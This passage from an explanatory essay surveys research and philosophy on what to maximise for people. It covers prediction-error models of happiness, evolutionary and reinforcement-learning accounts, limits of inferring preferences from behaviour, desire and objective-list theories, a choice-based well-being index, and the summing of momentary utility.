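In the replication, a sure euro raised happiness by 0.14 and an expected euro by 0.06, while prediction errors cancel out on average. Someone who cared only about her next happiness rating would therefore refuse a gamble for gains unless its average outcome was more than twice the sure amount. The replication did not test whether people choose this way, but a later experiment compared what drove choices with what drove happiness.

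Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points they would earn if each car won, but they had to learn from experience which car won more often. They took both into account. When the car that won less often was the better bet because it offered more points, they chose it 61 per cent of the time in a version where the odds were fixed, and 76 per cent of the time in a version where the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

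Their happiness depended mostly on winning. With fixed odds, it averaged 64 out of 100 after a win and about 35 after a loss. Surprise about whether the car won explained 50 per cent of the variation in ratings, while surprise about the number of points explained 38 per cent. If the participants had chosen for momentary happiness, they should mostly have backed the likelier winner and ignored the prizes.

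This is evidence against the view that choices maximise only momentary happiness, but it comes from an artificial task. The researchers had told participants to maximise their points, so they had a reason to consider the prizes regardless of how they felt. They might also have been choosing based on how they would feel at the end. A simple tally of recent wins and losses explained happiness about as well as the formula with learned probabilities, so the ratings may show only that people like winning.

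### Why a perfect predictor would be no happier than zero

If happiness responds to surprises, it could help people learn. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, so a person could use her mood to judge whether her surroundings are getting better or worse. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* similarly proposes that well-being arises from detecting prediction errors and helps people change their behaviour.

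Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness as the prediction error itself. They use the word in an unusual way, because on their account pleasure is the reward and happiness is surprise about value. Let V̂ be a person's estimate of value, r the reward she receives and γ a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Then

happiness = r + γ·V̂(new situation) − V̂(old situation).

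So she can enjoy something while being unhappy overall. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but the news greatly lowers the value she expects from her future.

Now suppose she predicts perfectly, so that her estimate equals the true value V. The true value of the old situation is, by definition, the average of the reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

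V(old situation) = E[r + γ·V(new situation)].

Her expected happiness is therefore

E[r + γ·V(new situation)] − V(old situation) = 0.

For example, suppose a coin toss pays her £10 for heads and nothing for tails, and no rewards follow. If she knows the odds, the toss is worth £5 to her in advance. Heads is then a surprise of +5 and tails a surprise of −5, which average to zero. Adding £100 to both prizes doesn't change the surprises, because she expects the extra money. If she wrongly thinks heads has only a 30 per cent chance, she values the toss at £3, and the surprises of +7 and −3 average +2, the amount by which she undervalued the toss. Daswani and Leike call these two sources of happiness luck and pessimism. Luck averages out to zero, and pessimism disappears as she learns the odds.

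She could try to stay happy by always expecting too little, but she would have no reason to try anything unfamiliar. Daswani and Leike give an example in which a pessimist misses a better option that a more optimistic learner finds after one bad step. On this definition, happiness would be a poor thing to maximise even for someone who wanted nothing else.

The proof follows from the definition, so it doesn't show that well-informed people get no pleasure from life. The gambling results also fit the definition only loosely. People's average baseline was 0.60, above the middle of the scale, and sure amounts raised their happiness even though no gamble remained to surprise them. Daswani and Leike could reply that the offer of a sure gain was itself better than the average trial. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that in studies of perception people have more positive feelings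 when they predict successfully, which is harder to explain under the definition.

### Why happiness might depend on a moving reference point

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered an evolutionary explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). In their model, a person chooses whatever promises her the most happiness, and natural selection has shaped how her happiness depends on her success at tasks such as finding food. The model assumes that happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and that she cannot tell two options apart if the happiness they promise differs too little.

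Suppose a farmer's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't detect differences below half a point. If this scale were spread evenly over harvests from 0 to 1,000 sacks, she could only tell two plans apart if they differed by at least 50 sacks. But her realistic plans might all produce between 480 and 520 sacks. If her happiness went from 0 to 10 over that range, she could detect a difference of 2 sacks and would choose better. In the simplest version of the model, happiness is best arranged as a single step, low below a reference point and high above it.

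A narrow scale stops being useful when her prospects change. If new land let her harvest about 700 sacks, every plan would score 10 and she would have no reason to prefer one to another. The reference point therefore has to follow what she can achieve. Her own past results and her neighbours' results are both guides to this, so she gets used to improvements and compares herself with her neighbours. Rayo and Becker conclude that happiness keeps returning to its long-run average.

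People in this model maximise happiness, but they don't necessarily become much happier over time. The farmer keeps choosing the plan she expects to make her happiest, and her harvests improve, but her reference point rises with them. The model explains why selection could produce habituation and comparison if the two restrictions hold. It doesn't show that human happiness has those restrictions or that selection acted in this way.

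Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a related idea with simulated learners. Each learner moved around a grid looking for food, which gave a reward of 1, while empty squares gave 0. The researchers scored learners by the total reward they collected, but let them learn from a different signal:

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − expected reward) + w₃·(r − aspiration).

The second term makes the signal depend on what the learner has come to expect from an action, and the third compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues treated f as the learner's momentary happiness and looked for the weights that led to the most food.

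On a small grid where the food stayed in one place, the best learner with only the comparison term collected an average of 2,097 units of reward, compared with 1,322 for the best learner with only the ordinary reward. With an aspiration of 0.95, the comparison learner gets a signal of −0.95 from each empty square it visits. Untried squares still have a value of zero, so it keeps moving to new ones until it finds the food. An ordinary learner gets zero from every empty square and wanders at random. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, learners with both expectation and comparison did best, collecting 2,846 units compared with 840 for the ordinary learner.

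The comparing learner is less happy even when it reaches the food, where its signal is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 although no other square is better. Lowering the aspiration makes the signal more pleasant, but at −0.1 even an empty square gives +0.1, so the learner will probably settle there and never find the food. In these simulations, the learners that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy.

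The size of the advantage partly reflects how poorly the ordinary learner explores. Programmers can encourage exploration in other ways, such as by adding a bonus for novelty. Dubey and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of happiness is very simple. Human comparisons are more complicated than a fixed aspiration. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal rewards lowered people's average momentary happiness whether they got more than their partner or less. If people simply compared their reward with their partner's, getting more should have made them happier.

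### Wanting something without liking it

So far, "reward" has meant both what a person enjoys and what makes her come back for more. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain handles these separately. He calls the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". He links wanting, but not liking, to the chemical messenger dopamine.

Peciña, Cagniard, Berridge and colleagues tested this in 2003 with mice that had a genetic mutation, which left about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutant mice left the starting box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less often and needed fewer trials to learn the task. The researchers then put sugar solution in the animals' mouths and counted the mouth and tongue movements that mice make in response to pleasant tastes. The mutants made no more of these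 movements than ordinary mice.

The mutants' effort on the runway showed how much they wanted sugar, which is closer to decision utility than to experienced utility. Someone who saw only the runway would probably conclude that they enjoyed sugar more. If people can also want something more without enjoying it more, a gambler who goes to great lengths to place another bet may not enjoy gambling more than others do, or at all. We would then need evidence about her feelings as well as her choices.

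But mouth movements are only an indirect sign of pleasure, and the separation may be less clean in humans. Blain and Rutledge describe an earlier experiment in which a drug that raises dopamine made small rewards produce about as much happiness as larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine affects only wanting.

### Goals that people generate

In all these accounts, a person has a fixed source of reward, such as food or money. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, observes that people also invent goals. One of his examples is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. He proposes that people choose goals by each goal's expected prediction error, which is roughly how much better than expected pursuing the goal will turn out.

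For a given goal, let V be the true value of pursuing it and V̂ the person's current estimate. Her total discounted prediction error is

(r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + γ²(r₂ + γV̂₃ − V̂₂) + …

Each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. What remains is the discounted total of the rewards minus the first estimate. On average, this equals

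U = V − V̂.

Suppose a pianist is choosing what to practise. A piece she has mastered has a value of 10, as she expects, so U = 0. A new piece has a value of 6, but she expects 3, so U = 3. A piece far beyond her has a value of 0, as she expects, so U = 0. She picks the new piece, but once she has learned it and knows its value, it no longer attracts her.

Gershman allows for people who also care about value itself. They score each goal by V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. If the pianist's α is 0.2, the mastered piece scores 2 and the new one 3.6, so she still learns the new piece. If her α is 0.5, the scores are 5 and 4.5, so she plays the mastered piece.

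The proposal fits several earlier findings. In one experiment that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds could take pencils within easy reach or jump for higher ones. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. Adults often prefer tasks they are getting better at, and many prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. But other explanations also fit. Jumping could just be fun, and someone might want rising pay because she expects her expenses to rise.

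Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully specified algorithm. Researchers still need to test whether expected prediction error predicts which goals people choose, whether differences in α explain why people choose differently, and whether dopamine has a causal role. It is also unclear how anyone could follow the rule. The pianist has to foresee that the new piece will be better than she expects, but if she knew by how much, she could correct her estimate and U would fall to zero. Gershman's equation requires the estimate to stay fixed, or to change slowly, while she pursues the goal.

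If he is right, a person has many objectives over her life, and the rule that generates them is more stable than they are. What she wants this year would then be a poor guide to what she will want after she gets it. Gershman also mentions the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what someone finds rewarding. What she wanted before the birth may be little help in working out how to benefit her afterwards.

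### How well people know what they want

A person can also be uncertain about her objective. She may have no settled preference until someone asks, or have one she discovers only through experience. Even if she knows that she wants to be happy, she may misjudge what will make her happy.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked for *constructed* preferences in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They had 55 business students write the last two digits of their social security number, as if it were a price, next to each of several products. The students said whether they would pay that amount, then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy the product. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Almost all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a simpler computer accessory,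 so their preferences looked orderly even though an irrelevant number had influenced the amounts. The effect may not be robust, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects when they used the same procedure for ordinary goods in 2012.

The economist Charles Plott held that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. If so, arbitrary influences should weaken with experience. John List tested this at a sports-card show, in a study published in 2003. He gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to exchange it for the other. If what people received had no effect on what they preferred, about half should have traded. About 45 per cent of professional dealers did, but only about 23 per cent of ordinary visitors.

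List also found that people traded more readily as they gained experience, which supports Plott. But dealers may think of a collectible as stock to sell, so their willingness to trade may show that they have learned how to trade rather than what they enjoy. People also can't get this kind of practice for many important decisions, such as choosing a career, which they make only a few times.

Someone who knows what she wants may still make *forecasting errors* about how she will feel. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues studied decisions about tenure, a permanent university post. Assistant professors predicted that their happiness in the first few years after the decision would be about 5.9 on a seven-point scale if they got tenure and 3.4 if they did not. Former assistant professors whose decisions came within the past five years reported about 5.2 and 4.7. The predicted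 gap was around 2.5 points, but the actual gap was about 0.5.

The forecasters and the people who had failed to get tenure were different people, and may have differed in other ways. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that studies of this kind exaggerate the error, because people asked to predict their general happiness tend to predict how they will feel about the event instead. Even so, the direction of the error matters to anyone who treats choices as a guide to happiness. People who choose the option they expect to be better for their well-being, as they did 83 per cent of the time in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, may still choose the wrong one.

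### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

An observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation still could not work out from that alone what she wants and which of her actions are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the observer would need further assumptions.

They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including any biases and weaknesses. Together they produce her behaviour:

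p(R) = her behaviour.

The observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of p and R lead to the same behaviour, as the choice between the two jobs shows.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Job she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Money more than sleep | Picks the best option for her aims | $140,000 |
| Sleep more than money | Gives in to the larger salary | $140,000 |
| As little money as possible | Always picks the worst option for her aims | $140,000 |
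| Nothing | Takes the better-paid job out of habit | $140,000 |

Further observations won't settle the matter, because for each account of her wants there is a planner that fits everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help either. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct pair of p and R generates her behaviour, so the shortest program for her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for that pair. But a short extra instruction turns any description of her behaviour into a degenerate explanation, for instance that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. Such explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest possible one. The true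 explanation, with its separate accounts of her aims, biases and lapses, may well be more complicated.

Observers have to add assumptions about which choices reflect goals and which are mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Economists commonly assume that people choose according to their preferences, apart from random errors that are more frequent when two options are close in value. This rules out the woman who always picks what is worst for her, but it also treats a systematic weakness, such as always giving in to a larger salary, as a preference. Observers can also assume that certain influences are never reasons. For example, if a person's social security number should not affect how much she values a keyboard, an observer can count its effect as an error.

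An observer can also trust what people say about their choices. But statements are behaviour too, and they need interpreting. "I regret taking that job" could express a real preference for sleep or just a habit of complaining. Treating regret as a sign of a mistake is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' survey rarely said it was a mistake to choose against happiness, but this shows that they wanted something else only if people can recognise their own mistakes.

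## Maximising what people want, or a list of goods

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who revived experienced utility, came to doubt that people want to maximise it. In a December 2010 interview (Jarden, 2011, *An Interview with Daniel Kahneman*), he said he used to think that well-being meant experienced utility, but life satisfaction had turned out to be the goal people mainly care about. He argued that a measure of well-being has to respond to what people want, so he now used a "hybrid model" that covered both.

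Kahneman went further in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). The economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it. Kahneman replied that people don't try to maximise happiness in that sense. They want to maximise "their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives", which leads them in quite different directions. This was one of his reasons for leaving the field. He thought people want this because pleasant moments pass quickly but memories of them last. Yet he did not adopt life satisfaction as the right target. In 2022 he said that his theory of well-being had failed to match what people wanted for themselves, which had baffled him, and that he had moved on to other work.

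Kahneman's claim about what people want is stronger than the evidence for it. He relied partly on the finding that satisfied people tend to have what most people strive for, such as conventional success. In the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues and by Fleurbaey and Schwandt, life satisfaction was only slightly closer than happiness to what people would choose. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, about 60 per cent preferred high life satisfaction and 40 per cent being happy day to day. Those students don't represent the public, but if other groups are similarly divided, an argument from what people want won't support the same target for everyone.

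### From what people want to what is good for them

Suppose Kahneman was right about everyone. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. People aim at life satisfaction.
2. Whatever people aim at is what is good for them.
3. So life satisfaction is what is good for them.
4. Anyone who wants to benefit people should maximise what is good for them.
5. So anyone who wants to benefit people should maximise their life satisfaction.

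The philosopher Michael Plant, who thinks well-being consists in happiness, objects that the first premise has no bearing on what well-being consists in unless the second is true. He rejects the second because of an example adapted from John Rawls. A brilliant mathematician who knows all her options develops an overriding desire to count blades of grass. She spends her days counting them and is miserable. The second premise implies that her life is going well, which Plant finds implausible.

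In Rawls's version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), counting grass is the man's only pleasure. Rawls accepts that it is good for him, and a hedonist could agree. Plant's unhappy grass-counter is a better test because she gets what she wants without enjoying it. A defender of the second premise could reply that her desire sounds like a compulsion and she might prefer to be rid of it. But if she is glad to have the desire and still miserable, the defender has to say that her life is going well.

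Desire theorists accept the second premise outright. Others think only that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a view of this kind, on which people try to choose what will make them happiest. This evidence is only as good as people's forecasts of their own happiness, which were poor in the study of tenure decisions.

A desire theorist also has reason to doubt the conclusion. If a woman wants to be satisfied with her life, the desire theorist agrees that satisfaction is good for her. But if she also wants her brother to finish college, his graduation is good for her too, whether or not it makes her more satisfied. The desire theorist aims to fulfil all the woman's desires. Life satisfaction is only one of the things she wants, and on this view it would no longer be good for her if she stopped wanting it.

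### Respect for people's own aims

Another reason for giving people what they want doesn't depend on any theory of well-being. A government that raises its citizens' happiness by sacrificing things they care about more is overruling them about their own lives. Even a hedonist might think the government has no right to do that.

This argument applies to people's ends more than to their means, so an adviser can correct the shoppers in Fleurbaey and Schwandt's example, who wrongly expect buying things to satisfy them. Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that a survey question is useful for policy if people believe it comes close to their goals, even if they are bad at achieving those goals.

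According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, medical students' rankings of hospital posts agreed with their predictions of happiness and life satisfaction only about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Benjamin thinks it unlikely that so many of them were mistaken about one of the most important decisions of their lives. Some put prestige or their spouse's preferred city first. An official who reassigned these students to make them happier would be replacing their goals.

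It can be hard to tell whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. A man who wants a large house may never have considered whether he would still want it if it made him no more satisfied. Respect for him gives other people a reason to serve the aims he already has, but it doesn't help him decide whether to keep them.

### How to count desires

The simplest desire theory adds up a person's fulfilled desires, subtracts the frustrated ones and gives more weight to the stronger ones. A desire is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not she knows or feels anything about it. *Determinants of Well-Being* describes this kind of theory as standard in welfare economics. The theory leaves each person to decide what her good includes. In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips sees why this appeals to anyone who has given up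 on proving that knowledge is better than honour, or poetry better than a pub game. But he thinks the theory loses its appeal as philosophers revise it to fix its problems.

One difficulty is deciding how to count fulfilled desires. Philips compares a gardener who has few desires and fulfils most of them with a city professional who has many more and fulfils a smaller share. Suppose the gardener fulfils 18 of 20 equally strong desires and the professional fulfils 70 of 100. If we subtract frustrated desires from fulfilled ones, the gardener scores 16 and the professional 40. If the share matters instead, the gardener does better, with 90 per cent fulfilled compared with 70 per cent.

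Someone maximising either score could raise it in strange ways. The professional could reach 100 per cent by giving up the 30 ambitions she hasn't achieved. She could raise the total by acquiring new desires that are easy to fulfil. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless but very addictive drug, in guaranteed supply, which gives its users no particular pleasure. Every morning they wake up with a strong desire for it and fulfil the desire at once. If desires are counted one by one, these could outweigh everything else in a person's life. Parfit's remedy was to count only global desires, which would include the desire not to live as an addict.

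### Informed desires

A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass, not knowing that the water is contaminated. Getting what he wants would not be good for him. A common fix is to count only informed or rational desires, which Philips describes as those a person would have if she knew all the facts, vividly imagined the alternatives and made no mistakes in reasoning. The man would then want clean water. This fix seems to fit the spirit of the theory, since he only wanted the contaminated glass because he wanted a safe drink.

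The repair is less convincing when none of the person's other desires support the correction. Philips mentions people who prefer not to be joyful because they feel unworthy of happiness, and very depressed people who want only to be left in bed. More facts might change some of their minds, but a man could know every fact about himself and still feel unworthy. A desire theorist who says that this man would want happiness if he were rational seems to be assuming that happiness is worth wanting.

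Philips presses this point with Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy or whether it is holy because they love it. People filter out ill-informed desires because these are often for things that aren't good for the person who has them. So something other than those desires must determine what is good for her, and an informed person wants a thing because it is good for her. A desire theorist can answer that what is good for her is what she most deeply wants, as with the thirsty man. That answer works as long as every correction to her desires can be traced to a deeper desire.

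Informed desires may also be desires that nobody has. In another of Philips's examples, a child in a remote village in New Guinea might prefer living on a ranch in Montana to living in her village if she knew about both, but she has never heard of Montana or ranches. If she ended up on a ranch and flourished, it would not be because she got something she had wanted. A fully informed version of a person may also need different things from the actual person. She would have no use for lessons that the actual person may badly need, because she would already know everything. For this reason, some philosophers ask what the informed version would want for the actual person.

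### Desires about distant things

Parfit also asks you to imagine meeting a stranger who has a serious illness. You feel sympathy and strongly want him to recover. Much later he does, but you have forgotten him and never find out. Your desire is fulfilled, but this hardly seems to have made your life better.

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. This excludes desires about a stranger, but it is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. A mother in exile may never learn how her children are doing. Her desire that they prosper is arguably about their lives, but her desire to have been a good mother to them is about hers, and events she never hears about could frustrate it.

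Another option is to count a desire only if the person knows or believes that it has been fulfilled. This makes the boundary clearer, but if belief alone were enough, someone successfully deceived about her marriage would lose little or nothing by the deception. Desire theory was attractive partly because it took seriously what people want to be true outside their own minds.

### When the choice changes the desires

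Someone choosing between lives is often also choosing what she will want. The philosopher Krister Bykvist has asked what is best for a person whose preferences depend on her choice. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and we rate how strongly she would favour each life from 0 to 10.

| What she does | How she would then rate parenthood | How she would then rate childlessness |
|---|---|---|
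| Has a child | 9 | 4 |
| Has no child | 5 | 7 |

Whichever she chooses, she will prefer the life she has, so both options pass the rule "choose a life you will be glad you chose". Some people have the opposite problem. A man might long for the city when he lives in a village, and for the village when he lives in the city, so neither choice passes.

The woman could compare the 9 with the 7 and decide to have the child. But the two ratings come from different versions of her, who may use the numbers differently. The desire behind the 9 also exists only if she has the child, much as the addict's desire exists only if he takes the drug. Most people feel that a parent's love and an addict's craving are different, but a theory that counts only the strength of desires cannot explain why.

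She could instead go by what she wants now. This rules out the drug, but it also puts a ten-year-old's plan to become a footballer ahead of the adult's later preference for teaching. Or she could count only the desires she would have whichever option she took. This also rules out the drug, but which choice is best can change once she has acted. Before the birth, her future attachment to the child does not count, because she would not have it if she stayed childless. After the birth, she would have it in every future open to her, so it counts in full, and a choice that was worse by this rule before the birth may now be better.

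### Wanting too little

People's desires also adapt to circumstances they did not choose. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so how far their remaining desires are fulfilled is a poor measure of how well they are doing. He cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

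Sen took the widows' answers as a sign that they had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier. The survey was about health, not desires, and some widows may have been reluctant to complain. Still, anyone who relied on the answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the men.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme told them about it. A theorist of informed desires can deal with this case, since the women wanted better conditions once they knew more. A harder case is a woman who knows all about schools but has come to believe that education isn't for people like her.

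*Determinants of Well-Being* mentions attempts to reconcile preference-based well-being with preferences that adapt, and cites the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. He starts from people's tendency to favour what they already have. If everyone has this tendency, a series of changes that people want at each step won't lead them back to where they began, so we can speak of progress even while preferences change. But this argument does little to address the case of the woman who never wants the first change.

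Adapting is not always bad, either. A singer who will never be good enough for the opera may come to love teaching, and her friends would be wrong to keep pitying her. Outsiders often assume that disabled people who say their lives go well have merely lowered their standards. To tell harmless adaptation from harmful adaptation, we need some idea of what people should not have to learn to do without.

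### Goods that count whether or not anyone wants them

Nussbaum proposes a list of ten *capabilities*, which are real opportunities to do or be something. They include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the opportunity to eat. Sen also uses capabilities, but he has declined to endorse a fixed list and prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

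Nussbaum's list is mainly an account of what governments owe their citizens. An objective list theory goes further and counts the goods themselves, not just the opportunity to have them, as part of a person's well-being. On such a theory, the women in Andhra Pradesh were already badly off before anyone told them that they were.

The main objection to a list of goods is that a person could have everything on it and feel no connection to any of it. For example, a hermit whose neighbours insist on befriending him would score higher on friendship, even though he wants only to be left alone. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that something is good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware.

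List theorists can reply that freedom and happiness are also on the list, so forcing company on the hermit would probably do him more harm than good. That may be the right overall verdict, but it still implies that the unwanted friendships do him some good. Shelly Kagan has explored a view that avoids this implication, on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are good. The friendships would then benefit the hermit only if he came to appreciate them. Education could still benefit the woman who doesn't want it, because she might go to school and love it. But on this view a painter who gets no pleasure from her masterpiece gains nothing by having painted it, and many list theorists would disagree.

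Kagan's proposal is a good answer to the hermit, but it provides no method for maximising. Someone choosing between the two jobs has to know how much friendship is worth a given amount of health, and most lists come without weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to longevity, education and standard of living. That rule is simple, but it needs to be justified. One alternative is to ask people how much each item is worth to them.

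### Why satisfaction scores are weak evidence of preferences

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013) that people's answers about how satisfied they are give poor evidence of how far their preferences are met. He separates preference utility, which reflects how well a person's preferences are satisfied, from the quality of her experiences. The two can differ because people have preferences about things outside their own minds. The deceived wife may give her life 9 out of 10 although something she cares about deeply has gone wrong.

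Adler also points out that people differ in what they prefer and in how they use the scale. Suppose an extra $10,000 a year raises one man's satisfaction by 0.4 points but doesn't change that of another, who cares about other things. The average of 0.2 describes neither man. Or suppose two women's preferences are equally well satisfied, but one never rates anything above 7 and the other answers 9. An official who wanted to help the worse-off woman would pick the first for no good reason.

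Fleurbaey and Schwandt are more hopeful about satisfaction surveys, but they accept much of this. They write that researchers who want to infer a common set of preferences from a survey of different people have to assume that the respondents would rank lives in the same order and turn that ranking into scores in the same way. They call this "a tall order". They also find that most people apparently try to raise their own score, but this does not show that one person's 7 equals another's.

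Adler thinks stated-preference surveys, which ask people to choose between described options, are a much better way to learn what people prefer. A choice between two options doesn't depend on what a person means by a score of 7. But it can still be ill-informed, and irrelevant numbers may influence it, as they did the students' offers for the keyboard. Someone interested in *rational* preferences would have to correct for both.

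### Building an index from people's choices

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot proposed a way to turn such choices into a target in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They assume that a person's utility, in the sense of how far her preferences are met, depends on many aspects of her life. For small changes,

change in utility ≈ b₁Δx₁ + b₂Δx₂ + … + bₙΔxₙ,

where Δx is the change in an aspect and b is its weight, or how much one more point of it is worth to her. Someone building the index would go through these steps:

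1. List the aspects of life that people might care about. The 2014 list had 136, drawn from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists.
2. Ask people to choose between options that differ in these aspects. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of slightly more love in your life or slightly more sense of control over it.
3. Estimate from the choices how much each aspect is worth compared with the others.
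4. Ask people at regular intervals how they rate each aspect of their own lives.
5. Multiply the change in each rating by its weight and add up the results.

The weights work like the prices that economists use to combine apples and haircuts into a single measure of consumption.

Suppose the index covers three aspects of life, health, financial security and friendship, each rated from 0 to 100. A woman choosing between the two jobs values 5 extra points of health as much as 10 of financial security, and 8 of health as much as 10 of friendship. If health has a weight of 1, financial security must have a weight of 0.5 and friendship 0.8. She then predicts how her life would change if she took the $140,000 job instead of the $80,000 one.

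| Aspect | Weight | Predicted change | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.0 | −10 | −10 |
| Financial security | 0.5 | +30 | +15 |
| Friendship | 0.8 | −5 | −4 |
| Total | | | +1 |

By this index, she should just about take the better-paid job. If financial security had a weight of 0.4, the total would be −2 and she should refuse the job. The formula is also meant for small changes, and 30 points is a large one. With the original weight, if the last 15 points of security were worth half as much to her as the first 15, the total would be −2.75.

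The total also depends on which aspects are on the list. Suppose someone added "peace of mind about money" with a weight of 0.4, and she predicted a gain of 20 points. The total would rise from +1 to +9 even though the job hadn't changed, because the index would count much of the same benefit twice. With 136 aspects, overlaps are hard to avoid. Leaving out something she cares about would also distort the total.

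The real survey had about 4,600 respondents in the United States. They gave high weights to aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom. Happiness and life satisfaction also received high weights, but some aspects that surveys rarely cover did at least as well. UCLA Anderson Review reports that feeling happy was not particularly high on the list. Respondents cared much less about knowledge, skills and understanding the world. Longevity mattered less to them than health. Anxiety hardly mattered to them, although one of the four well-being questions in Britain's household survey is about it.

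These weights suggest that the Human Development Index gives too much importance to education and longevity, at least if the aim is to give Americans what they want. An objective list theorist could reply that people undervalue knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the weights measure how much people value a little *more* of something. People who can already read and expect to live to 80 may not care much about slightly more education or a slightly longer life, even if they might give up almost anything else before they gave up reading.

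High weights for morality and family happiness also bring back the problem of desires about distant things. A father may choose an option that he knows is worse for him because it is better for his daughter. If that choice raises his index, the index measures what he wants, which includes more than what is good for him. Such an index may suit a government that wants to respect its citizens' priorities, but it is less suitable for someone trying to find out what would benefit the father.

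By about 2022, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers' list had grown to more than 2,000 possible aspects, and they were working with government agencies in New Zealand and Israel to test alternative measures. The researchers did not consider their index ready for policy use. In a 2025 working paper, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Kundu report more than a million choices involving 126 aspects, made by about 3,400 people recruited online. Family well-being, financial security and health had the highest weights, and the researchers suggest that theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction.

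## Maximising happiness

Benjamin and colleagues found that people want many things besides happiness, and a hedonist can accept this. But to maximise happiness, she needs a way to measure how much of it an afternoon or a career contains.

### Adding up moments

The scheme that Kahneman and colleagues set out in 1997 starts with *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a single moment feels. People can report it as they go along, for example by turning a knob, and researchers can supplement the reports with physical signs such as facial expressions. Zero stands for a neutral moment, with pleasant moments above it and unpleasant ones below. The *total utility* of an episode is its instant utility added up over time. If u(t) is instant utility at time t,

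total utility = ∫ u(t) dt.

*Remembered utility* is different, because it is the person's own rating of the episode afterwards.

Suppose a woman has six free hours and can either go for a hike or stay at home with a novel. On the hike, she would spend four hours climbing at 1, an hour at the summit at 6 and an hour coming down at 2. The novel would give her six hours at 3. The totals are

hike: 4 × 1 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 12

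novel: 6 × 3 = 18

so she would get more happiness by staying at home.

This arithmetic treats an hour at 6 as twice as good as an hour at 3, which her reports may not justify. Her ratings may only show which moments are better than others, and an hour at the summit could be worth five hours with the novel. The summit hour would then count as 15, the hike would total 21 and she should go. The position of zero also matters when the options differ in length. Ten hours at 1 add up to 10, and two hours at 4 add up to 8. But if the moments she rates at 1 are neutral, we have to subtract 1 from every rating, and the totals become 0 and 6.

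Kahneman and his co-authors worked out when such a sum is meaningful. They propose these conditions:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given a technical assumption about continuity, they prove that these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

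∫ v(u(t)) dt,

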